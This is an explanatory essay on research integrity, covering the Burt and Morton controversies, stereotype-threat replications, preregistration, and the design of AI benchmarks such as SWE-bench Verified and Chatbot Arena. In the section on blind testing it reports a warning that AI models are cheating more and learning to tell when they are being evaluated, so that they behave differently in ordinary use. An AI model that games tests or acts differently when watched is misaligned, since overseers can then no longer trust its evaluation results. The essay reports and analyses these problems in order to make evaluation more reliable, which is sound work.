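Leslie Hearnshaw, Burt's official biographer, had access to Burt's diaries and letters. In 1979 he concluded that Burt had produced spurious twin data, invented figures showing a decline in school standards, and falsified the history of factor analysis. According to Hearnshaw, neither Burt nor any assistant did fieldwork after 1955, yet the number of separated twins in Burt's data had risen from 21 to 53 by 1966. The British Psychological Society accepted his finding of fraud in 1980.

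Two books then defended Burt. The first was by Robert Joynson, and its publisher promised it would show that "Burt must be exonerated". Fancher (1989) reviewed it in *Fixing it for heredity*. The second, Fletcher's *Science, Ideology, and the Media* (1991), was openly a case for the defence. Fletcher found a real mistake in Kamin's argument. Kamin had counted a 1958 publication as a separate study of "over 30" pairs with the same correlations, but it was the text of a lecture in which Burt had reprinted his 1955 table. Burt had therefore reported the suspicious correlation in two studies of different sizes, not three. The NYU notes still list the lecture as a study of 30 pairs.

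Another detail in Fletcher's book supports the case against Burt. Burt told Jensen that the 0.944 in the 1955 table was a misprint for 0.904. If so, the 0.944 of 1966 matches a misprint, most likely because Burt copied it from the old table instead of calculating it from 95 pairs. He may have done this through carelessness, but a copied figure provides no information about the new twins.

Fletcher has an innocent explanation for the growing sample. Burt had asked colleagues and readers for more twins for years, and he was still sorting through test results from his time in London's schools. His secretary, Gretl Archer, remembered scrolls about a metre long, with a column of scores for each pupil and coloured crosses that might have marked twins. During the Second World War, someone had thrown sacks of his papers into a damp coal cellar in Wales. Archer destroyed most of what remained after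 Burt died in 1971. Fletcher reports that the psychologist Liam Hudson advised her to do so, and Fletcher calls this "a strange recommendation indeed".

With the scrolls, a sceptic could have counted the twins and recalculated the correlations. That check might still have failed, because Burt adjusted scores when they disagreed with teachers' opinions of a child, and the scrolls might not have recorded the adjustments. Fletcher argues that nobody can prove fabrication without the scrolls. Chamarette replies that historians should accept the most probable explanation, since this was never a criminal trial.

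The evidence makes fraud more likely than not, but psychologists can reject Burt's numbers without deciding whether he was honest, because he never showed where they came from. His defenders point out that later studies of separated twins found similar correlations. That supports his estimate but doesn't show that he measured it, since a psychologist as well informed as Burt could have invented a plausible figure. In 1992 the British Psychological Society decided to stop taking positions on alleged misconduct by dead members, and it has no official view on which of Burt's publications are safe to use.

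### Samuel Morton's skulls

Samuel Morton, a Philadelphia physician who died in 1851, left far better evidence. He collected about a thousand human skulls and measured their volume to compare the brain sizes of different races. Others used his work to defend slavery. He first filled the skulls with seed, but the results were inconsistent, so in the 1840s he switched to lead shot.

In 1978 Stephen Jay Gould, an evolutionary biologist at Harvard, accused Morton of unconscious bias. Gould imagined him filling a large African skull lightly, then pushing extra seed into a small European one with his thumb. Gould's bestseller *The Mismeasure of Man* made the story famous. Gould had worked only from Morton's published figures, without measuring any skulls.

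For *The Mismeasure of Science*, Lewis, DeGusta and colleagues (2011) remeasured 308 of the 670 skulls for which Morton had published volumes. They found seven clear errors in his measurements with shot, and these did not favour white people. Morton had overestimated three of 13 Egyptian skulls, more than chance would predict, but he had classified those three as Black, so bias should have made him underestimate them. Lewis and colleagues also found mistakes by Gould, who had wrongly excluded six small Native American skulls, which raised that group's average.

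Weisberg and Paul (2016) pointed out in *Morton, Gould, and Bias* that this was less of a defeat for Gould than it had looked, because he had never disputed the measurements with shot. He had used them as the accurate standard and argued that the earlier measurements with seed were biased. When Morton switched from seed to shot, the average for African skulls seemed to rise much more than the average for white ones, as if he had underfilled the African skulls when using seed. Remeasuring the skulls could confirm the results with shot but could not show how Morton had handled the seed.

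Morton had published individual seed measurements only for Native American skulls. Mitchell (2018), in *The fault in his seeds*, found some of the other seed measurements handwritten by Morton in his own copy of his 1840 catalogue. Researchers could then compare seed and shot measurements of the same African and white skulls for the first time.

| Group | Average rise from seed to shot, Gould's estimate | Average rise in skulls with both measurements |
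|---|---|---|
| African | 5.4 cubic inches | 1.9 (5 skulls) |
| Native American | 2.2 | 2.2 (111 skulls) |
| White | 1.8 | 3.4 (22 skulls) |

The new figures reverse the pattern that Gould thought he had found. Gould had compared an average for 29 African skulls with a later average for only 18 of them, because Morton had borrowed many of the skulls in his first study and never measured them with shot. The new evidence is still limited, since it includes only five of the 29, and Mitchell accepts that Gould's charge could still be right.

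The dispute began over whether Morton had distorted his science in general and has narrowed to how he filled a few dozen skulls with seed. This was possible because the evidence survived. Gould himself praised Morton for publishing his data, calling it a "rare and precious gift".

However, accurate data did not make Morton's conclusions sound. The German anatomist Friedrich Tiedemann measured hundreds of skulls in the 1830s and obtained averages much like Morton's. Morton used his averages to rank the races, whereas Tiedemann focused on how widely the sizes overlapped, concluded that the races were intellectually equal, and condemned the slave trade.

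### Who may use genetic data

Probably few of the people whose skulls Morton collected had agreed to it. Modern genetic studies depend on volunteers who consent under certain conditions and whose genomes can identify them even without their names. Research agencies therefore share their data only with scientists whose projects they approve.

This arrangement has caused a dispute over research on intelligence. In 2022 James Lee, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, complained that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) was refusing scientists access to its genetic database for studies of intelligence and education. In the same year, Cleveland State University dismissed a tenured professor after the NIH found that he had misused restricted data in research on ancestry and intelligence. Supporters of the restrictions can cite his case as evidence that misuse is a real danger. People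 who volunteered for medical research may feel betrayed if someone uses their DNA to rank races, and others may decline to volunteer in future.

But refusing access also gives people a reason to suspect that the agency is afraid of the answer. Researchers can't use the data to disprove that suspicion if they aren't allowed to analyse it. Refusals can also hinder the sibling studies that geneticists use to separate the effects of genes and upbringing.

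An agency could reduce the suspicion by judging proposals on their methods and on what the volunteers agreed to, not on the result it expects, and by publishing its reasons for each refusal. It could also promise critics of a published study the same access the original researchers had, without necessarily giving out copies of the data. UK Biobank, for example, which holds the British genomes used in the missing-heritability study, lets approved researchers run their analyses on a secure platform.

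### Truth in testing

Disputes over test questions have a longer legal history. Until the late 1970s, American students who took a college entrance exam received a score but could not see their mistakes. In 1979, New York passed a "truth-in-testing" law that required publishers of admissions tests to give the state their validity studies and to release the questions and answers soon after reporting the scores. Students could also obtain their own answers.

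Publishers objected mainly that they needed to reuse questions. They put some old questions into each new exam so that they can compare scores from different years. If this year's students do better than last year's on those questions, they are probably stronger, and the publisher can allow for this when converting marks into scores. Once the old questions are public, a better result may only mean that students have practised them. Publishers also warned that writing more questions would raise fees. The Association of American Medical Colleges sued over its copyright in the medical school admission test, and the litigation lasted more than a decade.

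The law soon proved useful. In 1981, when publishers had begun to release questions more widely, Daniel Lowen, a 17-year-old in Florida, challenged an answer on a preliminary version of the SAT, the main college entrance exam. The question described two pyramids, one with a triangular base and one with a square base, whose triangular faces were all identical equilateral triangles. Students had to work out how many faces the new solid would have if the pyramids were joined at a triangular face. The official answer was seven, because the pyramids have nine faces between them and two disappear at the join. Lowen realised that two pairs of the remaining faces line up to form single flat faces, which leaves five. The publisher had to raise the scores of about 240,000 students.

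Admissions testing survived the law. For many years, the SAT's owner released the questions from some test dates and kept others for reuse. This worked reasonably well because a student can learn only a limited amount from old exams. AI developers, by contrast, can train a model on every released question and thousands of variations on each.

### The end of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of how well AI models program. Each task gives a model a description of a real problem in one of 12 open-source projects, along with the code as it was before a programmer fixed it. The model writes a fix without seeing the tests that will check it, and passes only if the fix solves the problem and breaks nothing else.

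The original SWE-bench of 2023 contained many unfair tasks. OpenAI hired software engineers to review 1,699 of them, three to each task, and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. It abandoned this version 18 months later. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

Many tasks were still unfair. OpenAI chose 138 that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers examine each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In one task, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the task description, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. Another task described one bug, but its tests checked the fixes for three.

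These 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other task would score about 84%, and the best models had reached 80.9%. Much of the recent slowdown in scores may therefore have come from flaws in the benchmark rather than limits of the models. The true number of flawed tasks is probably higher, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362.

OpenAI also found contamination. Its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an option called "edit_only", which the description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included information from its training about roughly which version of the software had introduced that option. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points on the 500-task benchmark, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six months.

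OpenAI tested whether other models had seen the tasks. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, correct fix and tests, then 15 turns to draw this information out of another model without revealing too much of it. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce some of the fixes or descriptions, and Gemini needed only a task's identification number to do so.

This evidence shows that all three models had seen some tasks, but not how much this raised each model's score. OpenAI had an interest in the outcome because it competes with the other two companies. However, it was criticising a benchmark it had created, and it reported that its own model had seen tasks too. Anyone can check its examples of unfair tests because the tasks are public. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

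Hiding the benchmark would not have prevented this contamination, because the fixes were already in the projects' public code, which AI developers use to train models. Developers can search their training data for canary strings, unusual pieces of text that benchmark designers insert to mark a file as a test. But the same answer may also appear in a project's release notes, which the benchmark's canary string doesn't mark. To ensure that a model hasn't seen the answer, someone generally has to write a new question and keep it private.

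OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases of contamination and no model could reproduce a complete fix. OpenAI reports scores on the public part of that benchmark, so contamination may eventually become a problem there too. OpenAI also called for more privately written tests, which are expensive because experts must create the tasks and sometimes mark the answers.

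### Testing on blind data

Keeping a test private makes its flaws harder for outsiders to find. If SWE-bench Verified had been secret, they would not have known about "get_annotation", and a model that failed the task would have looked less capable. They would also have had to trust that the questions were secret, which is difficult when a developer pays for the test, as OpenAI did with the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Running a test can also expose its questions, because a company may be able to record what an evaluator sends to a model on its servers.

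In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that keeps its test data hidden from developers. Under its plan (NIST, 2026), one group of participants supplies original data that nobody else can obtain, along with a task to perform on them, and another group submits models. NIST tests the models in an isolated environment and publishes their scores with measures of uncertainty. Because NIST tests every model on the same data and uses the same scoring rules, the results are easier to compare than figures that companies produce themselves.

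The programme is still small. It began with three tests and results for a single model, but NIST hopes to expand it to hundreds of tasks. The programme's web page, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, lists the first subjects as quantum science, genomics and public safety, all involving image analysis. Participation is voluntary, so a company that expects a poor score can choose not to take part.

AITE deals well with contamination but leaves the quality of the questions to NIST and the people who supply the data. A hospital or laboratory that knows its field thoroughly can still write an ambiguous task or record a wrong answer. Lowen found the mistake in the pyramid question because he could see the question and the official answer, whereas a developer in AITE will see mainly a score. NIST could ask a second group of specialists to attempt a random sample of tasks from each dataset, and could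 then publish how often they disagreed with the official answers.

### Compromises between publication and secrecy

Most evaluators will want something between a fully public benchmark and a fully secret one.

| Arrangement | What outsiders can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Questions, answers and scoring | Developers can train models on the answers |
| Delayed release | Everything, but only later | Evaluators constantly need new questions |
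| Public sample | The sample, and any gap between public and private scores | The hidden questions may be worse than the sample |
| Confidential audit | The auditor's findings | Outsiders have to trust the auditor |
| Full secrecy | The score | Outsiders can't find bad questions |

Delayed release follows New York's approach. An evaluator keeps a test secret while it is in use and publishes it when a replacement is ready, so critics can then check the evaluator's methods. To prove that nobody has changed the questions in the meantime, the evaluator can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the test file at the start. This is a short code calculated from the file, and changing even one word would produce a different code.

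An evaluator can publish a sample of its test questions and keep the rest hidden. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry ministry, recommends using the hidden questions to detect contamination. If a model does much better on the public questions, it has probably learned some of the answers. The evaluator has to divide the questions at random, because otherwise the model may do worse on the hidden ones only because they are harder.

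The hidden part also has to be large. Suppose a model gets 83% on 400 public questions and 75% on 100 hidden ones. The 95% margin of error on that eight-point difference is about nine points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 hidden questions, the margin would fall to less than five points, and the same difference would be strong evidence of contamination. ISED adds that developers can use public questions to generate new training material, so evaluators would have to hide a large proportion of a test to reduce the risk substantially.

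Some tests should stay secret even if contamination were impossible, because they contain instructions for making weapons or breaking into computer systems. A confidential audit may be the only option for these tests. ISED suggests telling the public how the evaluator created and validated such a test, perhaps with harmless examples, while sharing sensitive details only with suitable governments, oversight bodies and developers.

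An auditor should check a random sample of questions. OpenAI examined tasks that a model had struggled with, which is a good way to find flaws but can't show how common they are across the benchmark. If an auditor checked 100 random questions from a large test and found five bad ones, the true share would probably be between 2% and 11%. A company could then judge, without seeing the questions, whether its narrow loss to a rival meant anything. It would be more likely to accept the finding if it had helped choose the auditor before the test.

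None of these arrangements stops a model from detecting that it is being tested. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, warns that models are cheating more and learning to tell when they are being evaluated. Even a new question can look artificial, perhaps because the instructions are unusually tidy or the files contain only what the task requires. A model that detects this may behave differently in ordinary use. Secrecy alone doesn't make a test look real, though evaluators can make their tests more like real work.

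## Preregistration

Open data let outsiders repeat an analysis but don't show what else the researchers tried. A psychologist might compare two groups on five measures and publish only the one on which the groups differed. An AI company might test many versions of a model and announce only the best score. Anyone who recalculates the published result will get the same answer, but that result is misleading without the unpublished ones.

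Preregistration is meant to prevent this. Researchers post a time-stamped public record of their hypotheses, measures and planned analysis before they know the results, so readers can compare the finished study with the plan.

### Choosing an analysis after seeing the results

Psychologists usually call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05. This means that data at least as striking would turn up less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect. The 5% applies to a single analysis chosen beforehand. If there is no effect and a researcher runs k independent analyses, the chance of a false alarm is much higher:

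chance of at least one significant result = 1 − 0.95^k

If there is no real effect and each analysis has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 23% with five independent analyses and 64% with twenty. Analyses of the same data usually overlap, so the true figures are somewhat lower, but they still exceed 5%.

Researchers can do this without meaning to deceive anyone. A researcher who finds no effect may notice that one group seems to have misunderstood the instructions, drop that group and try again. That may be a good reason to drop the group, but the researcher might never have looked for it if the first result had been what they hoped for. The psychologist Michael Inzlicht, who built part of his career on stereotype threat, has described common practices in his field as "borderline dishonest" in hindsight.

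*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* tried to repeat 274 positive findings from papers published between 2009 and 2018, and got a significant result in the same direction for 55% of them. Selective analysis may explain some of the failures, but chance and changed circumstances also play a part.

Researchers can upload an ordinary preregistration without anyone reviewing it, and if the results are dull, the study may never be published. *Stereotype Threat*, a teaching text by Ehrhardt, Gourdon-Kanhukamwe and Ninković, describes a stricter alternative, the registered report, in which a journal reviews the hypotheses and methods and accepts the study before anyone collects data. The journal then publishes the results whatever they are. This also addresses publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive findings and leave out the rest.

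### Stereotype threat and the score gap

Stereotype threat is the risk of confirming a negative stereotype about one's own group. *Stereotype Threat and the Intellectual Test Performance of African Americans* (Steele and Aronson, 1995) proposed that this risk distracts or worries Black students during tests and so lowers their scores.

In their first experiment, Steele and Aronson gave 114 Black and white Stanford students a 30-question verbal test, made up mostly of hard questions from a graduate school entrance exam. They told one group that it was a genuine test of verbal ability and a second group that it was for research on how people solve problems. They told a third group the same thing as the second, but also encouraged them to treat the test as a challenge. Steele and Aronson expected Black students to do worse than white students only when they thought the test measured ability.

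Black students who thought the test measured their ability scored significantly lower than the other Black students. But stereotype threat theory also predicts that the test's description should matter more to Black students than to white ones, and the test of that difference gave a p of about 0.19. Steele and Aronson then left out the challenge group, which they thought had obscured the effect, and p fell to just under 0.08. They reported both numbers, but no earlier plan specified whether the challenge group would count, so a reader can't know whether they would have dropped it if the first result had been significant.

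They then rightly ran another experiment, with 40 participants, all women, ten in each combination of race and test description. This time the difference was significant (p < 0.01). Questionnaires in both experiments showed no sign of the distracting thoughts that were supposed to cause the effect, and the one in the second experiment showed no extra anxiety either.

The idea appeared a year after *The Bell Curve* and offered a new explanation for the gap in test scores. If the testing room depressed Black students' scores, part of the gap would reflect neither genes nor schooling. Checking individual questions for bias could miss this effect, since the effect would lower performance on all of them. The remedy might be as simple as new instructions. New York Times Magazine's *Claude Steele has Scores to Settle* (1995) introduced the experiments as a response to the question of why African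 Americans scored lower on standardised tests. Steele (1997) also applied the theory to women taking mathematics tests.

Sackett, Hardison and Cullen (2004), in *On Interpreting Stereotype Threat as Accounting for African American–White Differences*, corrected a common misreading of the experiments, that the gap disappears once the threat does. Steele and Aronson had adjusted the results for the students' earlier SAT scores. In the first experiment, Black students had averaged 592 on the verbal section and white students 632. Equal adjusted scores therefore mean that Black students did as well as white students *with the same SAT scores*. Without the threat, the gap was about as large as SAT scores would predict, and with the threat it was larger.

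Sackett and colleagues found the mistake in 14 of 16 articles in the popular press that compared the two groups, and in 10 of 11 scientific articles and chapters. One of those was by Aronson, although he and Steele had labelled the adjustment in the original paper. Preregistration could not have prevented these misreadings, because they happened after publication. Sackett and colleagues suspect that people checked the finding less carefully because they welcomed it.

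### A registered report in Dutch schools

By the 2010s, several reviews that pooled published experiments had found that stereotype threat lowered women's mathematics scores by an average of 0.24 to 0.48 standard deviations, equivalent to about 4 to 7 points on the IQ scale. But pooling published experiments does not correct for those that found no effect and were never published.

*The influence of gender stereotype threat on mathematics test scores* (Flore, Mulder and Wicherts, 2019) is a registered report of an experiment in 86 classes at 21 Dutch schools. The 2,064 pupils, mostly aged 13 or 14, had 20 minutes to answer 20 questions from an international mathematics survey. Within each class, pupils were randomly assigned to read an introduction saying either that boys and girls had performed differently on the test or that they had performed equally well.

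The plan explained how many girls the study needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.30 standard deviations, it would take 278 girls if their scores were unrelated. Classmates share a teacher and often resemble one another, so the researchers multiplied this number by a correction for classes of 25 and an assumed correlation of 0.10 between classmates:

1 + (25 − 1) × 0.10 = 3.4

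That gave a target of 946 girls. The correction was cautious, because every class used both introductions, so a good teacher would have helped both groups. With about 470 girls reading each introduction, the standard error of the difference is roughly 0.065. Even an effect of 0.22, the average in earlier studies of schoolgirls, would be more than three times that.

Girls who read the threatening introduction did not do significantly worse. Flore and colleagues had also registered a Bayesian analysis, which compares how well rival hypotheses predict the data. It treated four hypotheses as equally likely at the start, and the data then put the probability at 96% that there was no effect and 3% that the threat lowered girls' scores without changing boys'. The result was the same for the ten hardest questions and for pupils who cared most about mathematics.

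The study did not follow its plan exactly. Five out of six schools refused to take part, so the researchers replaced their random sample with willing schools, and the journal's editor approved the change. This makes the pupils less representative of the country, but it can't have created a false null result by favouring one introduction, because the researchers assigned the introductions at random within each class.

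A better objection is that the threatening introduction said that boys and girls differed but not who did better. Relatively few of the girls believed that boys were usually better at mathematics, so some may have thought it meant that girls did better. Flore and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the girls who did believe that boys were usually better and still found no effect, but that group was much smaller.

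### Eight replications of one experiment

Stoevenbelt and colleagues (2026), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated an experiment by Johns, Schmader and Martens (2005). The earlier researchers had found that women did worse on a mathematics test when it was presented as a way to measure gender differences, and that changing the instructions removed the effect. The 2026 report covers eight direct replications with 1,502 participants in total.

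| | Women | Effect of the threat on their scores, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2005 | 45 | −0.82 | −1.45 to −0.18 |
| Replications | 822 | −0.006 | −0.15 to 0.14 |

On the IQ scale, the original effect would be about 12 points and the new one a tenth of a point. The interval for the replications excludes even the smallest of the pooled averages, 0.24.

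The original interval also shows how a small study can exaggerate an effect. Its width implies a standard error of about 0.32, so the estimate had to exceed roughly 0.63 to be significant. If the true effect had been 0.2, a significant estimate would have overstated it at least threefold. When small studies are published mainly if they succeed, the literature will report large effects even if every researcher is honest.

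Dolan (2019) had already reported a more cautious view, independently of these replications. *Largest meta-analysis to date suggests the effects of stereotype threat* describes a review that found effects ranging "from negligible to small".

### Mary Murphy's defence

In early 2026 a newsletter republished an essay by Inzlicht on the downfall of stereotype threat. Murphy, a former student of Steele's who has studied the subject for more than twenty years, responded at length in *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*.

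Murphy distinguishes the experience of stereotype threat from its effect on test scores. She argues that people do worry about being judged by stereotypes, and cites nine new studies that measured such worries in more than 8,500 people from many social groups. This is probably true, and the failed replications don't contradict it. But she concedes the effect on scores, which is what made the theory important in the dispute over score gaps. In *Is Stereotype Threat Just Vibes Now?*, Inzlicht (2026) wonders when the theory stopped being about those gaps and became about how people feel in uncomfortable rooms. A commenter on Murphy's essay, apparently Steven Spencer, who helped develop the theory, replies that Steele's earliest article on it, from 1992, was about achievement at school, not tests. That may be so, but Steele and Aronson's 1995 paper was mainly about interference with test performance.

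She also argues that threat lowers scores only when the stereotype is on the person's mind, the test is very hard, and something is at stake, either the person's future or their group's reputation. In her view, many failed studies did not meet these conditions. The Dutch test was not especially hard, since the girls who read the threatening introduction got 57% of the questions right. But the original Stanford students were earning $10 in a laboratory and had nothing at stake except pride, and the replications followed a design that had supposedly already produced the effect. *On the Limits of Contextual Malleability in Cognitive Performance*, a commentary on the replications, rightly says that the theory has to specify in advance when the effect should occur. If researchers identify the missing condition only after a study fails, no study can count against the theory.

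Murphy's third explanation is that the culture has changed. Stereotypes about women and mathematics may have weakened, partly because schools took the research seriously, so instructions from the 1990s no longer threaten anyone. This is possible but hard to test, because nobody can rerun the experiments on the students of 1995. Inzlicht doubts it because he has heard that studies found little change in these stereotypes over recent decades. A change in culture also wouldn't explain why the early effects were so large in such small samples.

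Spencer raises a more specific objection in his comment. He reviewed the replication report and recommended publishing it, but he says the results are much less clear if researchers select participants as the original study did. Schmader, who co-wrote that study, had apparently argued for selecting them that way before the replications began, which makes the objection more persuasive than one raised afterwards. Spencer says the reanalysis is also preregistered, but readers can't judge it until they can see the numbers.

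On race, Murphy says a forthcoming meta-analysis, accepted as a registered report, found that the effect on Black people's performance has persisted while the effect on women has declined. Neither the Dutch study nor the eight replications tested race, so they can't refute this. But a meta-analysis is weaker evidence than a new experiment, because even careful planning can't recover unpublished studies. Alston, Darity and colleagues repeated earlier procedures at a historically Black university and found no effect on students' scores, whether the experimenter was a Black woman or a white man. That doesn't settle the question either, because students there may feel less threatened than at a mostly white university.

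A much larger study may settle the dispute. The Psychological Science Accelerator's *PSA005* describes a plan to test about 2,700 Black students at 27 American sites. The study has three procedures that should increase the threat and three that should reduce it, and it uses incoming results to find the combination with the strongest evidence of an effect. Testing several procedures answers in advance the complaint that a study used the wrong one. Murphy, a leading defender of the effect, is listed as a coauthor and so has helped set the terms of the test before seeing the results.

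The study has been slow. In *Using crowdfunding to finish the largest stereotype threat project* (2022), the Psychological Science Accelerator reported 1,025 students after four years and asked the public for money to reach a minimum of 2,000. The team was working on its final analyses in December 2024, and Murphy still described the study as in progress in 2026.

Given Murphy's defence, the race effect therefore remains an open question, and the claim that people feel threatened by stereotypes still stands. But even with this defence, the claim that a brief reminder substantially lowers women's mathematics scores fails, at least in the settings researchers have tested carefully.

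### When nobody checks the plan

In 2023 a team of prominent reformers published a paper that appeared to prove that better methods work. According to UC Santa Barbara, four laboratories had spent six years discovering and replicating 16 new findings, using preregistration, large samples and other good practices. The team reported a replication rate of 86%. It included Brian Nosek, who runs the Center for Open Science, the main home of preregistration in psychology.

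The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. *Retraction Note* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2024) lists the editors' reasons, which include choosing outcomes and analyses with knowledge of the data. The paper had stated that its analyses were preregistered, but the ones behind its main claim were not. All 17 authors accepted this error as grounds for retraction but disputed the other criticisms.

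Bak-Coleman and Devezer (2024), in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, found the discrepancy by comparing the paper with the project's own files. The team had originally planned to investigate whether effects decline as scientists keep studying them, not whether they replicate. The study also had a simpler flaw that registration could not have fixed. As the two critics explain in an earlier version quoted in *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023), it was not designed in a way that could show whether the good practices caused the high rate. That would have required a comparison with similar research done without them.

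Jessica Hullman (2024), in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, describes reviewing the case for the journal. The paper said its pilot studies were preregistered too, but she found only a handful of those preregistrations. A reviewer had raised the lack of information about the pilots before publication. Hullman came to think that rituals like preregistration can do harm by making weak research look rigorous. In a comment on her post, the statistician Andrew Gelman takes the milder view that preregistration can improve good science but can't make bad science good.

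The critics could show that the paper misdescribed its plan only because the files were public. But the check came from two volunteers after publication, and the journal's investigation took more than seven months. Reviewers of a registered report have the accepted plan when they read the results. An ordinary preregistration also needs someone to check the paper against the plan.

### The best of 27 models

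AI companies can choose among results on a scale that few psychologists could match. Chatbot Arena is a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into scores similar to chess ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) showed that some companies could test several versions privately and choose which to make public. It found 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to the Llama 4 release.

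Suppose that all 27 were equally good. Their scores would still differ, because each depends on which people happened to vote and on what they asked. If the errors follow a bell curve, the best score will on average be

true score + 2.0 × standard error

The multiplier rises with the number of versions, from 0 for one version to 0.56 for the better of two, 1.54 for the best of ten and 2.0 for the best of 27. With an illustrative standard error of 8 points, Meta's best score would be about 16 points too high. On the site's scale, a model with a 16-point lead wins 52.3% of votes against the other model instead of half. That advantage is trivial, but it can move a model past several close rivals. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to the site, and their scores differed by 17 points.

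In practice the versions were not equally good, and a company is entitled to release its best one. The inflation comes from using the same votes both to choose a model and to report its score. If the site collected new votes after the company had chosen, the expected error would return to zero. The site's operators disputed parts of the paper and pointed out that private testing was open to every company. Open access makes the contest fairer between companies that can afford to build many versions, but it doesn't make the scores more accurate.

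Llama 4 also had a problem that fresh votes would not solve. Meta advertised a second-place score of 1417, but the score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. A registration naming the exact model would have revealed the switch at once.

Singh and colleagues recommended that the site limit the number of private versions and stop letting companies withdraw scores. A simpler rule would be to publish, beside each score, how many versions the company had tested. Readers could then discount the best score from 27 versions more heavily than the best from two.

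### Answers locked away in advance

In February 2026, a group of mathematicians launched First Proof, a challenge made up of ten questions that had come up in their own research. They committed to their answers by posting encrypted proofs with the questions, and released the key about a week later. In the meantime, AI systems could not look up the proofs, and the mathematicians could not quietly replace one after seeing what the systems produced.

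Encryption fixed the answers in advance, but companies could still decide how many attempts to make, how much a person could help and which attempt to submit. OpenAI said that people had chosen the best of a few attempts for some questions and had occasionally suggested that the model pursue a promising approach. It first thought that six of its ten proofs were probably correct, then withdrew one of the six after reading the mathematicians' comments. The organisers presented the round as an experiment, not a benchmark, which was fair because a score of five out of ten would mean little to readers who didn't know how much help the model had.

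Fully preregistered AI evaluations are unusual. One example is Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), in which participants chatted for five minutes with a person and a model at the same time, then said which was human. Participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a particular persona, but only 36% of the time without the persona. Registration was valuable here because the instructions changed the result so much, but it can't show whether fooling someone for five minutes is a good measure of intelligence.

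*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a safety study by the research organisation Active Site, registered its main outcome in advance. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without AI models on tasks related to producing a virus. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. People with AI did better on some individual steps, such as growing cells, where 69% succeeded against 55%. Because the plan named the full sequence as the main outcome, the researchers could not present the more alarming figure as their main result. But the plan also committed the study to an outcome that only about nine people achieved, which is too few to show much about whether AI helps.

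Machine-learning researchers have also tried to make preregistration routine. A 2020 workshop at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, accepted papers based on their proposed experiments. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman et al., 2023) proposed a short template for recording decisions before testing a model. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, has chosen benchmarks before running a comparison.

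### What an AI preregistration has to fix

A useful plan would settle every decision that an evaluator could otherwise make after seeing a score.

| Decision | What can go wrong if it stays open |
|---|---|
| Tasks | The evaluator drops the ones a favoured model fails |
| Model version | The company reports its best version, or one that customers can't use |
| Prompt and tools | The evaluator keeps adjusting them for one model only |
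| Budget | One model gets more time or computing power than its rivals |
| Number of attempts | A single lucky success counts as an ability |
| Scoring | The evaluator picks a lenient or strict judge after reading the answers |
| Stopping rule | Testing ends when the score reaches the desired level |

The number of attempts a model gets can greatly change its score. A model that solves a task 30% of the time has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7^5) of solving it at least once in five independent tries. Either number may be useful, depending on whether someone can recognise the correct answer among the five, but the evaluator has to state in the plan which one they will report. The plan also needs a stopping rule. An evaluator who checks for a significant difference after each of five equal batches of tasks, and stops as soon as one appears, has about a 14% chance of a false alarm instead of 5%.

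Safety evaluations need an extra safeguard because the developer may want a low score. If the plan allows only one attempt, no tools and a small budget, the evaluator could truthfully report that a model failed to break into a computer system, even though a determined criminal would have succeeded with it. The plan should therefore commit the evaluator to a minimum level of effort, set with help from people who suspect the model is dangerous. Adversarial collaboration gives these people a formal role.

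AI evaluations also make it easy to register a prediction after seeing the result. Flore and colleagues could hardly have tested 2,064 pupils in secret before writing their plan, but a company can run a benchmark overnight, look at the score and register its "prediction" in the morning. The time stamp would be genuine, but it would not prove that the prediction came first. An independent evaluator can avoid this suspicion by registering before it receives access to the model, or by using new tasks the developer has never seen.

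Speed is less of an obstacle than the stereotype threat studies suggest, because an evaluator need not write a new plan for every model. It could register one protocol, have critics review it once, and apply it to each model on the day of release. The evaluator would have to update the protocol as the tasks became too easy for newer models, but it could run the old and new versions together for a while to show how much the change affected scores.

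A fixed plan can also preserve a mistake. METR's software applied the same faulty penalty to every model until March 2026, and a preregistration written in 2025 would probably have required that penalty. When the original sampling plan in the Dutch study became impossible, the researchers got an editor's approval for a change and described it in the paper. An AI evaluator that finds a broken task halfway through could similarly ask someone who has not seen the scores to decide whether to remove it, and could publish the results with and without the task.

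## Adversarial collaboration

A preregistered plan can still favour whoever wrote it. A researcher who believes in an effect will tend to choose conditions in which it should appear, while a sceptic may choose conditions in which it is very unlikely to. Both can follow their plans and publish opposite results.

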